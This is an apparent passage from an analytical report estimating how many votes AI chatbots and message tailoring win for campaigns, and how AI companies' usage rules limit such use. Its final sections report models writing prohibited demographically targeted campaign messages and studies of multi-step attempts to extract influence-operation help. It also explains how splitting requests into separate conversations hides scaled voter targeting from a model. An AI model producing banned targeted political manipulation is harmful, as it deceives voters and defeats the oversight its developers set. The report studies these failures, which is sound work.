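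Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists were still learning how to use AI in advertising after heavy losses. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. Neither fact shows that the ads had no effect. Journalists made the same mistake in 2012 and 2016, when they judged campaigns' use of data by who won.

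Some of AI's value to campaigns may come later. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. Chatbots can record what voters care about in the voters' own words, which no commercial file contains. But when Hackenburg and colleagues collected the same kind of information from participants, it made the chatbots only about 5 percent more persuasive.

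At least one field experiment was scheduled for 2026, in Brazil. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a plan to have an AI talk over WhatsApp around the October elections with people who distrusted the country's electoral institutions. The experiment should help show how persuasive AI is on an app people use every day. But it is designed to measure trust and belief in conspiracy theories, so it won't show whether AI can win votes.

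### An experiment that could settle it

A campaign with a large voter file could test the effects of both AI contact and tailoring by randomly dividing voters into three groups. The first would receive nothing. The second would receive a text inviting them to talk with an AI that has no data about them. The third would receive the same invitation, but their AI would have their voter-file record and scores and use them to choose its arguments. After the election, researchers would ask all three groups how they had voted, in a survey with no visible connection to the campaign.

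Comparing the first two groups would show whether AI contact wins votes, and comparing the last two would show what personal data adds. To measure uplift, the researchers would need a fourth group that received the same first text but whose replies were answered by volunteers. Otherwise they could not tell how many of the votes the campaign would have won without AI.

The main difficulty is the number of people required. For a race near 50 percent support, the standard formula is:

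**voters measured per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (difference)²**

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point, or 0.005, requires about 157,000 voters in each group. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting one half as large requires four times as many voters.

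In the table, a conversation is assumed to move vote choice by 2 points, close to what Lin and colleagues found for the pro-Harris chatbot.

| What the experiment has to detect | Difference in points | Voters measured per group |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation, among people who have one | 2 | 9,800 |
| Tailoring that adds 70 percent to it | 1.4 | 20,000 |
| Tailoring that adds 25 percent | 0.5 | 157,000 |
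| Tailoring that adds 5 percent | 0.1 | 3.9 million |
| A conversation, averaged over everyone texted, if 1 percent have one | 0.02 | 98 million |

The last row shows why texting everyone and then surveying everyone would be futile. Researchers could instead send a neutral opening question to the whole list, wait for replies, and randomly assign only the people who answered. Kalla and Broockman used a similar method when they compared only voters who had come to the door. If Santalucia's figures are right, Vector Political had well over 100,000 replies by July, which might have been enough to test whether its conversations won votes. The result would apply only to people who reply, so the campaign would still have to multiply it by the reply rate to estimate the effect across the whole list. The test would also miss any harm to the campaign's reputation among people who don't reply.

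An experiment needs fewer people if researchers have good information about voters' earlier opinions, because they can then measure how far each person has moved. Velez and colleagues had such information, and their estimate of the covert chatbot's effect on the $1,500 question had a standard error of 1.36 points with 2,566 people. At that precision, detecting a half-point effect would take about 75,000 people in each of two groups, roughly half as many as the formula gives. A realistic experiment could find out whether AI conversations win votes and whether tailoring adds a lot, but it still couldn't detect a 5 percent gain from tailoring.

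Ballot secrecy makes these effects expensive to measure, because researchers have to ask people how they voted and most don't answer. In the 2008 Wisconsin experiment, about 22 percent of the voters completed the follow-up survey. At that rate, a campaign would have to assign about 700,000 people to each group to get answers from 157,000, or 2.1 million people for three groups. It would also need a baseline survey to account for people's earlier opinions.

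Even a large survey can mislead if the texts change who answers it, as the canvassers' visits did in Wisconsin. When an effect is only half a point, a small change in who responds could hide it or produce a false one. Researchers can avoid surveys by assigning whole precincts and comparing the official returns, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with digital advertisements. But the returns include everyone who voted in the precinct, so if only 1 percent of them talked to the chatbot, the chatbot's effect would again be too small to detect.

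## What a vote would cost with and without AI

Until somebody runs such an experiment, researchers have to estimate AI's value to a campaign from the cost of getting a voter's attention and the effect of a message on an attentive voter. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this and estimated that a chatbot wins a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for an advertisement. Their study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, and Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75. The chatbot is cheaper in this estimate only because of an extreme assumption about how poorly advertisements work outside surveys.

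### Two experiments with similar results

The study includes two experiments with 10,417 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. In the first, in December 2024, some of the 5,150 participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented students should pay in-state college tuition. Others discussed the question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Chen and colleagues based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for canvassers, and told it to listen, show compassion and keep each reply under 60 words. In half of the conversations it posed as a human, which made it neither more nor less persuasive.

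The second experiment, in March 2025, used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 5,267 participants heard arguments on one of three issues. The table shows by how many percentage points each method raised the share of people who took the side it argued for.

| Issue | Chatbot | Video |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition, first experiment | 15.5 | 15.7 |
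| The same, five weeks later | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| In-state tuition, second experiment | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Letting transgender people use the restroom of their choice | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| Opposing a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |

Across the three issues in the second experiment, the chatbot and the advertisements did equally well by this measure. On the full five-point scale of agreement, the advertisements did slightly better. The study's only evidence on how long the effects last comes from the first experiment's follow-up survey, which 3,412 people took after five weeks.

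### How the study sets its prices

For advertisements, Chen and colleagues start with YouTube videos that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals told them that these cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election. The lasting effect in the survey was about 5 points, but participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that only 1 percent of the effect would survive in a real campaign, which leaves 0.05 points, or one vote for every 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, each vote costs $100.

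The researchers compared three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat, then ran a second set that offered them a dollar to do it. They also calculated the cost of hiring people on Prolific. They divided the cost of each conversation by the same 5-point effect, without reducing the effect.

| Recruitment | Conversations | Cost of each | Cost per vote |
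|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, unpaid | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta, with a $1 payment | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | none held for this estimate | $2.39 | $48 |

The Meta figures count anyone who typed at least one message as having had a conversation. In the paid test, 59 percent of the people who opened a chat typed nothing, so they saw only a greeting with no argument in it. If a conversation requires at least two messages from the voter, the paid method costs about $73 per vote instead of $53. Two messages is still fewer than the four or five that participants typically sent in the experiments.

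The 5-point effect is also a rough figure. It is close to the average effect across three questions about immigrants and college costs, while the effect on the tuition question alone was 7 points after five weeks. Using 7 points instead would cut every price by almost 30 percent without changing their order.

A more serious problem is that these are opinions about a policy, not votes, and such opinions move more easily than support for a candidate.

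### When advertisements keep more than 1 percent

The 1 percent is the lowest answer from a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals who study how survey results carry over to real campaigns. Chen and colleagues told them that a video had moved opinion by 16 points in a survey, and asked how much of that effect would remain in a real campaign one day after someone saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent and the highest was 60 percent.

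Chen and colleagues chose the lowest because campaign advertising often has minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They were asking whether chatbots posed a new danger, so it made sense to use assumptions that favored chatbots, and they still found no substantial threat. But this is a poor way to estimate which method a campaign should buy, because it assumes that advertisements lose 99 percent of their effect and chatbots lose none.

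The table recalculates the cost per vote for all three answers. The last column applies the same discount to the chatbot.

| Share of the effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot, no discount | Chatbot, same discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $48–$74 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $48–$74 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $48–$74 | $80–$120 |

At the experts' median, advertisements win a vote for about $7, much less than the chatbot would cost even if it kept its full effect. In that case, advertisements would still be cheaper if they kept slightly more than 2 percent of their own effect. If both methods lose the same share of their effect, a vote costs 48 to 74 times as much with the chatbot, because a conversation costs that many times as much as a view.

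The right discount for chatbots is probably between these extremes. Somebody who types several replies to a chatbot is paying attention, but may leave the room during an advertisement. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chatted through Meta were less engaged than those on Prolific. Voters also have reasons to distrust a campaign's chatbot that don't apply to survey participants.

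According to Google, these advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the $50 that the professionals reported. At Google's prices, a vote would cost $5 to $16 even if advertisements kept only 1 percent of their effect.

Two comparisons give figures closer to the experts' answer of 14 percent than to 1 or 60 percent, though neither tests that answer directly. In the tests that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed, an average advertisement in 2020 moved vote choice by about 1 point. Fourteen percent of that is 0.14 points, almost exactly Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of 0.13 for late contact in real elections, although the true effect could easily be zero. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, covert arguments in ordinary chatbot use had about 9 percent of the effect of an open conversation, or 19 percent among the people who received them.

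The calculation also counts the first day's fading twice, which makes advertisements look slightly too expensive. It multiplies the experts' estimate of how much of the immediate effect would remain after a day by the 5 points, which had already faded for five weeks.

Changing one person's opinion about tuition costs $7, but winning a vote for a candidate costs more. An advertisement that moves vote choice by 1 point in a survey wins a vote for $36 at a 14 percent discount. Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot moved vote choice by about 2 points. At $2.39 to $3.68 a conversation, each vote costs $120 to $184 even if the effect never fades, so advertisements remain cheaper.

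### Cheaper AI and better AI

An unpaid conversation on Meta cost $3.68, of which 5 cents paid for the AI and the rest for recruiting someone to talk to it. If the AI were free, the price of a vote would fall from $74 to $73. Newer chatbots write two to three times as many words per conversation, but even if this doubled or tripled the AI's cost, the total would hardly change.

More persuasive AI makes a bigger difference to the cost of a vote. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison, newer chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement when the issue was immigration and 2.3 times when it was the minimum wage. If the same share of their effect lasts as in 2025, the cost of a vote falls to $32 to $49 at the first ratio and $21 to $32 at the second. Both ranges are well below the original estimate for chatbots but still several times the $7 per vote for advertisements.

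At these recruitment costs, a campaign can't match $7 through persuasiveness alone, because a conversation would need a lasting effect of at least 33 points. The 2026 chatbots moved opinion on immigration by about 20 points before the effect had begun to fade. A campaign would do better to find people who cost less to recruit. If a chatbot were 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement, a whole conversation, including recruitment, would have to cost about 54 cents to match $7.

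If a campaign is going to text its voters anyway, it has already paid to reach them, and having a chatbot answer the replies adds only a few cents each plus the vendor's fee. If a conversation moves vote choice by 2 percentage points and 40 percent of that effect lasts, 5 cents of AI per conversation comes to about $6 per vote. The chatbot could be a bargain at that price, but it can win votes only from people who reply, so it may not win many.

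### How far each method can grow

A campaign can't keep gaining votes at the starting price, because it runs out of people to talk to. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. By Chen and colleagues' estimate, talking to all of them would win over 5,500 people, spread across the country and including many who would never vote.

Meta is much larger, but few users accept the invitation. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the paid offer to 130 million adults, about half the country, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They suggest this may be an upper limit, because people respond better to a university than to most other organizations. The dollar also helped, as 1.2 percent of accounts that saw the paid offer produced a conversation, compared with 0.4 percent (55 of 14,523) of those that saw the unpaid offer.

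YouTube estimates that a campaign could reach 42 million people in a month. If advertisements kept only 1 percent of their survey effect, they would produce 21,000 votes, fewer than the 57,000 from Meta. Chen and colleagues consider advertisements easier to expand, although on their assumptions the two methods produce almost the same number of votes per person reached. Advertisements have the advantage if they keep 14 percent of their effect, since the same 42 million viewers would then produce 294,000 votes.

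These are national totals, but no campaign needs votes spread evenly across the country. A campaign can reach far fewer people in a single close district.

### One race with 300,000 voters

Suppose a campaign contacts 300,000 people who will all vote, roughly the number who vote in a race for the House of Representatives. It shows them an advertisement that raises its candidate's support by 1 point in a survey. It can then use AI to tailor the advertisement and can text everyone an invitation to talk to a chatbot. The table gives low, middle and high estimates of the votes each step would add.

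| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the advertisement's effect that survives | 1% | 14% | 60% |
| **Votes from the advertisement, without AI** | **30** | **420** | **1,800** |
| Improvement from tailoring | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| **Votes added by tailoring** | **0** | **21** | **450** |
| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Effect of a conversation on vote choice | 1.4 points | 2 points | 5 points |
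| Share of that effect left on election day | 14% | 40% | 100% |
| **Votes added by conversation** | **3** | **24** | **750** |
| **All votes added by AI** | **3** | **45** | **1,200** |

The tailoring gains are the range that most experiments support. For conversation, the low and middle effects are close to what Lin and colleagues found for the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots, and the high one is their result for Mark Carney in Canada. The Spokesman-Review reports that in the same experiments, about 1 in 25 American participants switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland. If those fractions leave out people who already supported the candidate, they imply effects across all voters similar to those above.

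The middle value for how much the effect fades comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' one-month follow-up. The high estimate assumes that every conversation takes place just before the election and that none of its effect fades. It also assumes that five times as many people take part in conversations as the response to the midterm texts suggests.

In the middle estimate, AI adds 45 votes to the 420 the campaign would have won without it. If these come from voters switching sides, the margin moves by 90 votes, or 0.03 percentage points. Most House races are decided by more than 10 points, which would be 30,000 votes here. Even the closest House race of 2024, in California's 13th district, was decided by 187 votes out of about 210,000. At that turnout, the middle estimate would have moved the margin by about 63 votes.

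In the high estimate, the margin moves by 2,400 votes, or 0.8 points, which would decide some races every election year. But this estimate requires every assumption to favor AI. The 1,800 votes from the advertisement alone imply an effect of 0.6 points, slightly above the top of Kalla and Broockman's interval.

Very small effects can matter in a large and nearly tied election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If a campaign had contacted all of those voters, AI would have moved the margin by about 1,800 votes under the middle estimate. That could have changed the result, but with a margin so small, almost any other campaign activity could have changed it too.

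The campaign in the example has better uses for its time than tailoring. If it tested generic advertisements and found one 50 percent more effective than its first, it would gain 210 votes in the middle estimate. It could also send an ordinary turnout text to 300,000 people, 80 percent of them supporters. If the text had the effect Haenschen and colleagues measured in 2018, it would improve the campaign's margin by 450 votes without any AI.

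The count for conversation may still be too high, because it compares the chatbot with leaving replies unanswered. Volunteers could instead handle 3,000 conversations in 300 hours, at ten an hour, which a large campaign can manage. For that campaign, the chatbot mostly saves labor, and it adds votes only if it persuades voters better than volunteers do or if voters lose interest while waiting for a person to reply.

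The estimate for conversation comes from an American experiment that Lin and colleagues ran in 2024, so better models would raise it. If a 2026 chatbot were twice as persuasive about candidates, it would add 48 votes instead of 24. If the campaign could somehow get all 300,000 voters to talk to a chatbot, the 2024 model would add 2,400 votes.

### The midterm texts, counted as votes

The same calculation applies to the campaigns that used chatbots in 2026. The 20,000 to 30,000 conversations that Vector Political reported to NPR would have won 160 to 240 votes across all of the firm's clients under the middle assumptions, and 1,000 to 1,500 under the high assumptions.

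A Wisconsin court election is a clearer example because all the texts concerned one race. In April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos' chatbot to support Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court. The group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Deseret News (2026) reports more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. The two figures seem to describe the same people, so some of these "conversations" may have been a single reply.

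If all 10,000 were real conversations, the middle assumptions give 80 votes. That may be too low for this race. The group's cofounder said that less than two months before the election, most residents were unsure whom to vote for, so the chatbot could tell them something new. With the 5-point effect found in Canada and no fading, the estimate rises to 500 votes. Taylor won easily, so neither number would have changed the result.

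Neither report gives the cost of the texts. If each text cost 4 cents, the 1.1 million texts would have cost $44,000, or about $550 per vote on the middle assumptions and $88 on the high ones. Each conversation would have cost about $4, close to what Chen and colleagues paid on Meta. The two ways of recruiting voters are very different, but their prices are similar because about 99 percent of the people contacted in each case don't talk.

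### When both sides have the same tools

The example above gives AI to only one campaign. If both campaigns have equally good chatbots and reach the same kinds of voters, the 45 votes largely cancel out. They may not cancel exactly, because the parties have adopted AI at different speeds.

In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 64 percent of Republican consultants said they used AI at least daily, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. A year earlier the figures were 44 and 28 percent, so use grew quickly in both parties while the gap barely changed. Much of this use is probably drafting and research rather than talking to voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists using AI to simulate how voters would react to events, and reports that one operative expected AI agents to start phoning voters.

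Eric Wilson, who trains Republican campaigns to use AI, told NPR that Democrats hesitate to use it because of its harm to the environment and its effect on workers. But the Wisconsin chatbot campaigned for the liberal side, so not everyone on the left shares that hesitation.

If the 15-point gap also applied to persuasion tools, Republicans would gain about 15 percent of one side's uplift on average over many races, or 7 votes per race in the middle estimate. The effect would be larger in individual races where only one campaign had the tools.

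The models may give one side an advantage. In Chen and colleagues' second 2026 experiment, all four chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people 26.2 points toward the liberal position and 11.8 toward the conservative one, and GPT-5 moved them 20.9 and 11.9. This is not a fair test of the models, because each chatbot argued against the participant's own view, so the liberal and conservative arguments went to different people. Conservatives on Prolific may be easier to move on these two issues. Lin and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the left on vote intentions, since in Canada the largest gain went to the Conservative, Pierre Poilievre.

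Competition between campaigns could also raise prices. If several campaigns buy access to the same voters, each will pay more for a view or a reply, and voters who are invited to talk to a chatbot every day will probably accept less often.

### Little-known candidates

The 300,000-voter race is a contest between the two parties, the setting where persuasion is hardest. For ballot measures, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of about 3 points. An effect of that size in a nonpartisan city council election with 5,000 voters would add 150 votes, which can decide a seat.

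AI may also improve the quality of a small campaign more than that of a large one. Louis DeSipio, a political scientist quoted in UCI School of Social Sciences' *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), points out that local races seldom have professional consultants. AI could help a potential school board candidate understand the district and decide whether to run. In a Senate campaign with good writers and a testing budget, AI replaces work that people were already doing well. A candidate with no staff might otherwise send a poor leaflet or none, so AI could account for a large part of the 150 votes.

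The candidate still has to pay for printing and postage, and the opponent can use the same AI. If both campaign better, either one's advantage is smaller than 150 votes, although voters may learn more about both candidates.

### Repeated contact

A single view or conversation is also a small part of what a campaign can do over several months. For the price of one unpaid conversation on Meta, a campaign could buy 74 advertisement views. Those views would not have 74 times the effect of one, but a campaign considering chatbots should compare the conversation with all 74.

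The evidence so far gives campaigns little reason to expect repeated conversations to become more persuasive, though Chen and colleagues suggest they might by building trust. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the covert arguments heard them in more conversations (1.87 on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings), but their views did not change more.

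These were brief remarks in conversations about something else. Before the main experiment, the researchers had also paid the same users to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favored it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. If a voter had several such conversations with a campaign's chatbot, the effects might add up. But the voters most willing to come back are probably supporters already.

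### Voters who already talk to chatbots

Recruitment is the largest cost in all these estimates, but some voters would use a chatbot without being recruited. In May 2026, Change Research asked 1,892 people how they planned to learn about candidates. According to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15 percent said they were likely to use an AI chatbot, compared with 57 percent who named candidates' websites. In the race above, 15 percent would be 45,000 people. If each had a conversation as persuasive as the one in the middle estimate, those conversations would be worth 360 votes, 15 times as many as the campaign's own chatbot won.

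Actual use may be lower than these intentions suggest. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that chatbots get 650,000 political questions a week, or about one for every 400 American adults. At that rate, 300,000 voters would ask about 7,500 questions over the last ten weeks of a campaign. That would yield about 60 votes if every question came from a different person and led to a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

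A campaign also doesn't control these chatbots' answers to voters. It can publish material hoping they will find and repeat it, and Velez and colleagues note that biased sources could have larger effects than the covert instructions they tested. But the chatbot may also draw on the opponent's material, and it has no instruction to take the campaign's side. Only someone who could make a widely used assistant argue for one candidate could gain the 360 votes, and most campaigns can't do that.

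## What AI companies forbid and what their models do

Campaigns that want a chatbot or thousands of tailored messages usually rent a model from an AI company, which gives the company some control over how they use it. The company can forbid the use in its terms, train the model to refuse, or watch for customers who break the rules and close their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid using personal data to target voters, but their rules on campaigning in general differ. Their models have sometimes written material that the terms prohibited.

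### OpenAI's ban on campaign messages

OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying with its products. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The message can be text, sound or images, and the advocacy can be direct or implied. The rule applies to all users, not only official campaigns. The table compares some permitted uses with similar prohibited ones.

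| Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech, script or talking points for a person to deliver | Writing campaign emails, texts or robocalls at scale |
| Analyzing polls and campaign data | Deciding which voter should receive which message |
| Brainstorming slogans | Personalizing advertisements |
| Coding and administrative work | Connecting messages to software that sends them out |
| Preparing briefings for staff | Running a public chatbot that talks to voters or donors |

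OpenAI bans individualized political messages and those written for segments of the electorate, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

The ban covers targeting and tailoring, but it also covers a generic email sent to everybody, because it is based on scale and automation. A campaign can ask ChatGPT for a script that 500 volunteers will read to 50,000 voters, but it can't have ChatGPT turn that script into an email to those voters.

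A reminder to vote that names no candidate may not count as advocacy, but a campaign that used OpenAI's models to choose which supporters to remind would still break the rules. Arguing for a policy that isn't on the ballot falls outside the definition of campaigning, but OpenAI's separate ban on lobbying may cover it.

OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, the company confirmed that the ban on scaled campaign messages remained in force. It also refuses political advertisements on its platform "this cycle", so campaigns can't currently pay to place messages beside ChatGPT's answers, but the wording doesn't rule out such advertisements in later elections.

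### The Model Spec's rule on political manipulation

OpenAI's terms govern its customers. Its public Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said it intended the section on limits to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists a ban on helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views" among that version's highest-ranking rules.

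The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still barred models from providing advice or content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups", and neither users nor developers could switch this rule off. Models could write political content for a broad audience, provided that it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

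OpenAI gives examples of how a model should respond:

| Request | Desired response |
|---|---|
| A persuasive speech for a candidate | Write it |
| A letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | Refuse, and offer a letter that isn't aimed at him |
| Posts that use economic anxieties to stir anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 | Refuse, and offer posts about the economy for everyone |
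| A 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate | Give relevant facts and general arguments, without tailored persuasion |

The last example looks odd because the man is asking to be persuaded. OpenAI says that if the model agreed, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the voter they wanted to influence.

"Manipulate" has a broad meaning here. One prohibited request asks only how to turn Indian voters against their government, without mentioning lies or emotional pressure. OpenAI describes the rule as a cautious response to its models' growing persuasiveness, and says it restricts help with strategies and messages aimed at specific audiences. The rule therefore mainly restricts tailoring. It permits generic campaign messages but covers even a single tailored letter, which the ban on scaled messaging probably does not.

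OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, but some form of the political rule probably survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar overall, with the "red-line" principles unchanged. In the 2025 version, one of those principles committed OpenAI not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people in a targeted way or on a large scale, or to erode participation in civic life.

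*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, compares the two versions' main headings and shows that "Minimize harm" replaced "Stay in bounds", the part that had contained the political rule. The article doesn't mention that rule, but it reports that OpenAI moved a different one, on controlling side effects, from the top rank to a rank that users can override. Even if the political rule is still there, it may not have the same force.

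### Anthropic's narrower rule

Anthropic used to have the stricter policy. The company said in *Updating our Usage Policy* that it had consistently prohibited campaigning and lobbying. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, banned using Anthropic's products to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position" or to ask for votes or donations. Read literally, the policy would have barred a student from using Claude to write an opinion article about school funding.

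Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced this blanket ban with narrower restrictions from September 2025. Anthropic still took the risk to democratic processes seriously, but users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The new policy prohibits uses that are deceptive or that disrupt democratic processes, and it bans "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data".

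A campaign can now use Claude for ordinary advocacy, but not to choose or adapt messages using data about individual voters. The clause is less clear about messages for broad groups, such as a leaflet for renters under 30, which a campaign can tailor without looking at anyone's profile.

The next table applies the three rules to some likely requests. It assumes that nothing in the messages is deceptive.

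| Request | OpenAI's campaign ban | OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec rule | Anthropic's targeting clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for a candidate to deliver | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| One campaign email for every voter | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| An email aimed at young men, with no individual data | Prohibited if scaled | Prohibited | Unclear |
| A different email for each voter, based on the voter file | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
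| A campaign chatbot that has no data about voters | Prohibited | Allowed if it doesn't tailor its arguments | Probably allowed |

The companies differ most on the two uses that don't depend on personal data, the generic email and the chatbot. OpenAI forbids both, but Anthropic's clause on targeting doesn't cover them.

### Why OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion

OpenAI also used to check for the risk of persuasion before it released a model, under its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said it would rely instead on its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people used the models after release, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

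Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that detects manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might drop a risk from their frameworks just as their models were getting closer to posing it.

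An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, because the risk is vaguer than that of a chemical or cyber attack and hard to test before release. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe noted that the persuasive power of AI in politics was still contested.

The anonymous researcher is right that no test before release can show how many votes a model would win. But a survey experiment can show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, as Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of two versions of GPT-4o did. A company that routinely ran such experiments could notice an increase in persuasiveness before releasing the model.

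Without the tests, OpenAI's protection against political persuasion depends on whether its models follow their rules and whether it catches customers who break them.

### What models refuse

In spring 2023, OpenAI banned campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. That August, the *Washington Post* reported that ChatGPT had still written two such messages on request, one encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and one making the case for Biden to a city dweller in their 20s. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted safeguards that would not also block harmless material, such as advertising for small businesses.

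Academic experiments since then show that models readily argue for a political position. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the commercial models in their 2026 study complied with every request. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, argued about immigration policy in August 2025, when Anthropic's terms still banned promoting a political issue or position. Anthropic may accept this use by researchers, but the model could not check who they were.

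The study is weaker evidence about targeted campaigning, because the chatbots argued about policies rather than candidates and nobody asked them to tailor messages using a voter's profile. OpenAI's models could therefore comply with the researchers' requests without clearly breaking the Model Spec. Testing whether models follow the rules would require requests that the rules cover.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models against the published behavior rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each rule and AI models to judge whether the answers complied. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules in 79 percent of cases on average but scored lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation.

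One model from each company also judged its own answers against that company's rules. Anthropic's model scored 82 percent, OpenAI's 76 and Google's 64. These scores can't be fairly ranked because each company wrote different rules. Google's rules came from a 2022 research project, and Anthropic's from 2023.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately included many prompts likely to cause violations, so the scores also don't mean that GPT-4.1 breaks a fifth of its rules in everyday use. With only 20 prompts per rule, chance alone can put a rule's score off by about 20 points. The judges also made mistakes. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because a rule about preventing imminent harm told models to give only generic safety advice.

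Anthropic reports much better results for newer models. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test of Claude on 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and half were legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 percent).

The test is stronger for including legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would handle only half of the test's requests correctly. Some of the legitimate requests were for campaign content that Anthropic's terms had prohibited less than a year earlier. The company now counts it as an error when Claude refuses to write such content.

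The results don't show how well Claude resists voter targeting. Anthropic gives misinformation as its example of a harmful request and reports no separate score for targeting, although its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* describes earlier tests that did cover voter profiling. The prompts also imitate how people normally talk to Claude about elections, but a campaign that expected a refusal would word its requests more carefully.

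Claude did less well in longer simulated conversations in which someone tried step by step to get help with an influence operation, a covert effort to sway opinion through fake people or content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. Someone who fails can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 65 percent. At 6 percent per attempt, it would be 46 percent.

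Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an entire influence operation without human prompting. With their safeguards and training in place, the newest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, which suggests that they had been limited mainly by their refusals and not by a lack of ability.

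In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). It had said the same a year earlier.

### Why one request reveals so little

Suppose a model receives a request for a friendly note to a 68-year-old retired nurse, explaining why a candidate would keep her local hospital open. The request might come from her nephew, a volunteer who knows her, or a novelist, but it might also come from a program working through a list of 50,000 voters. The program can send each request as a separate conversation, so the model writing the nurse's note has no access to the other 49,999 requests.

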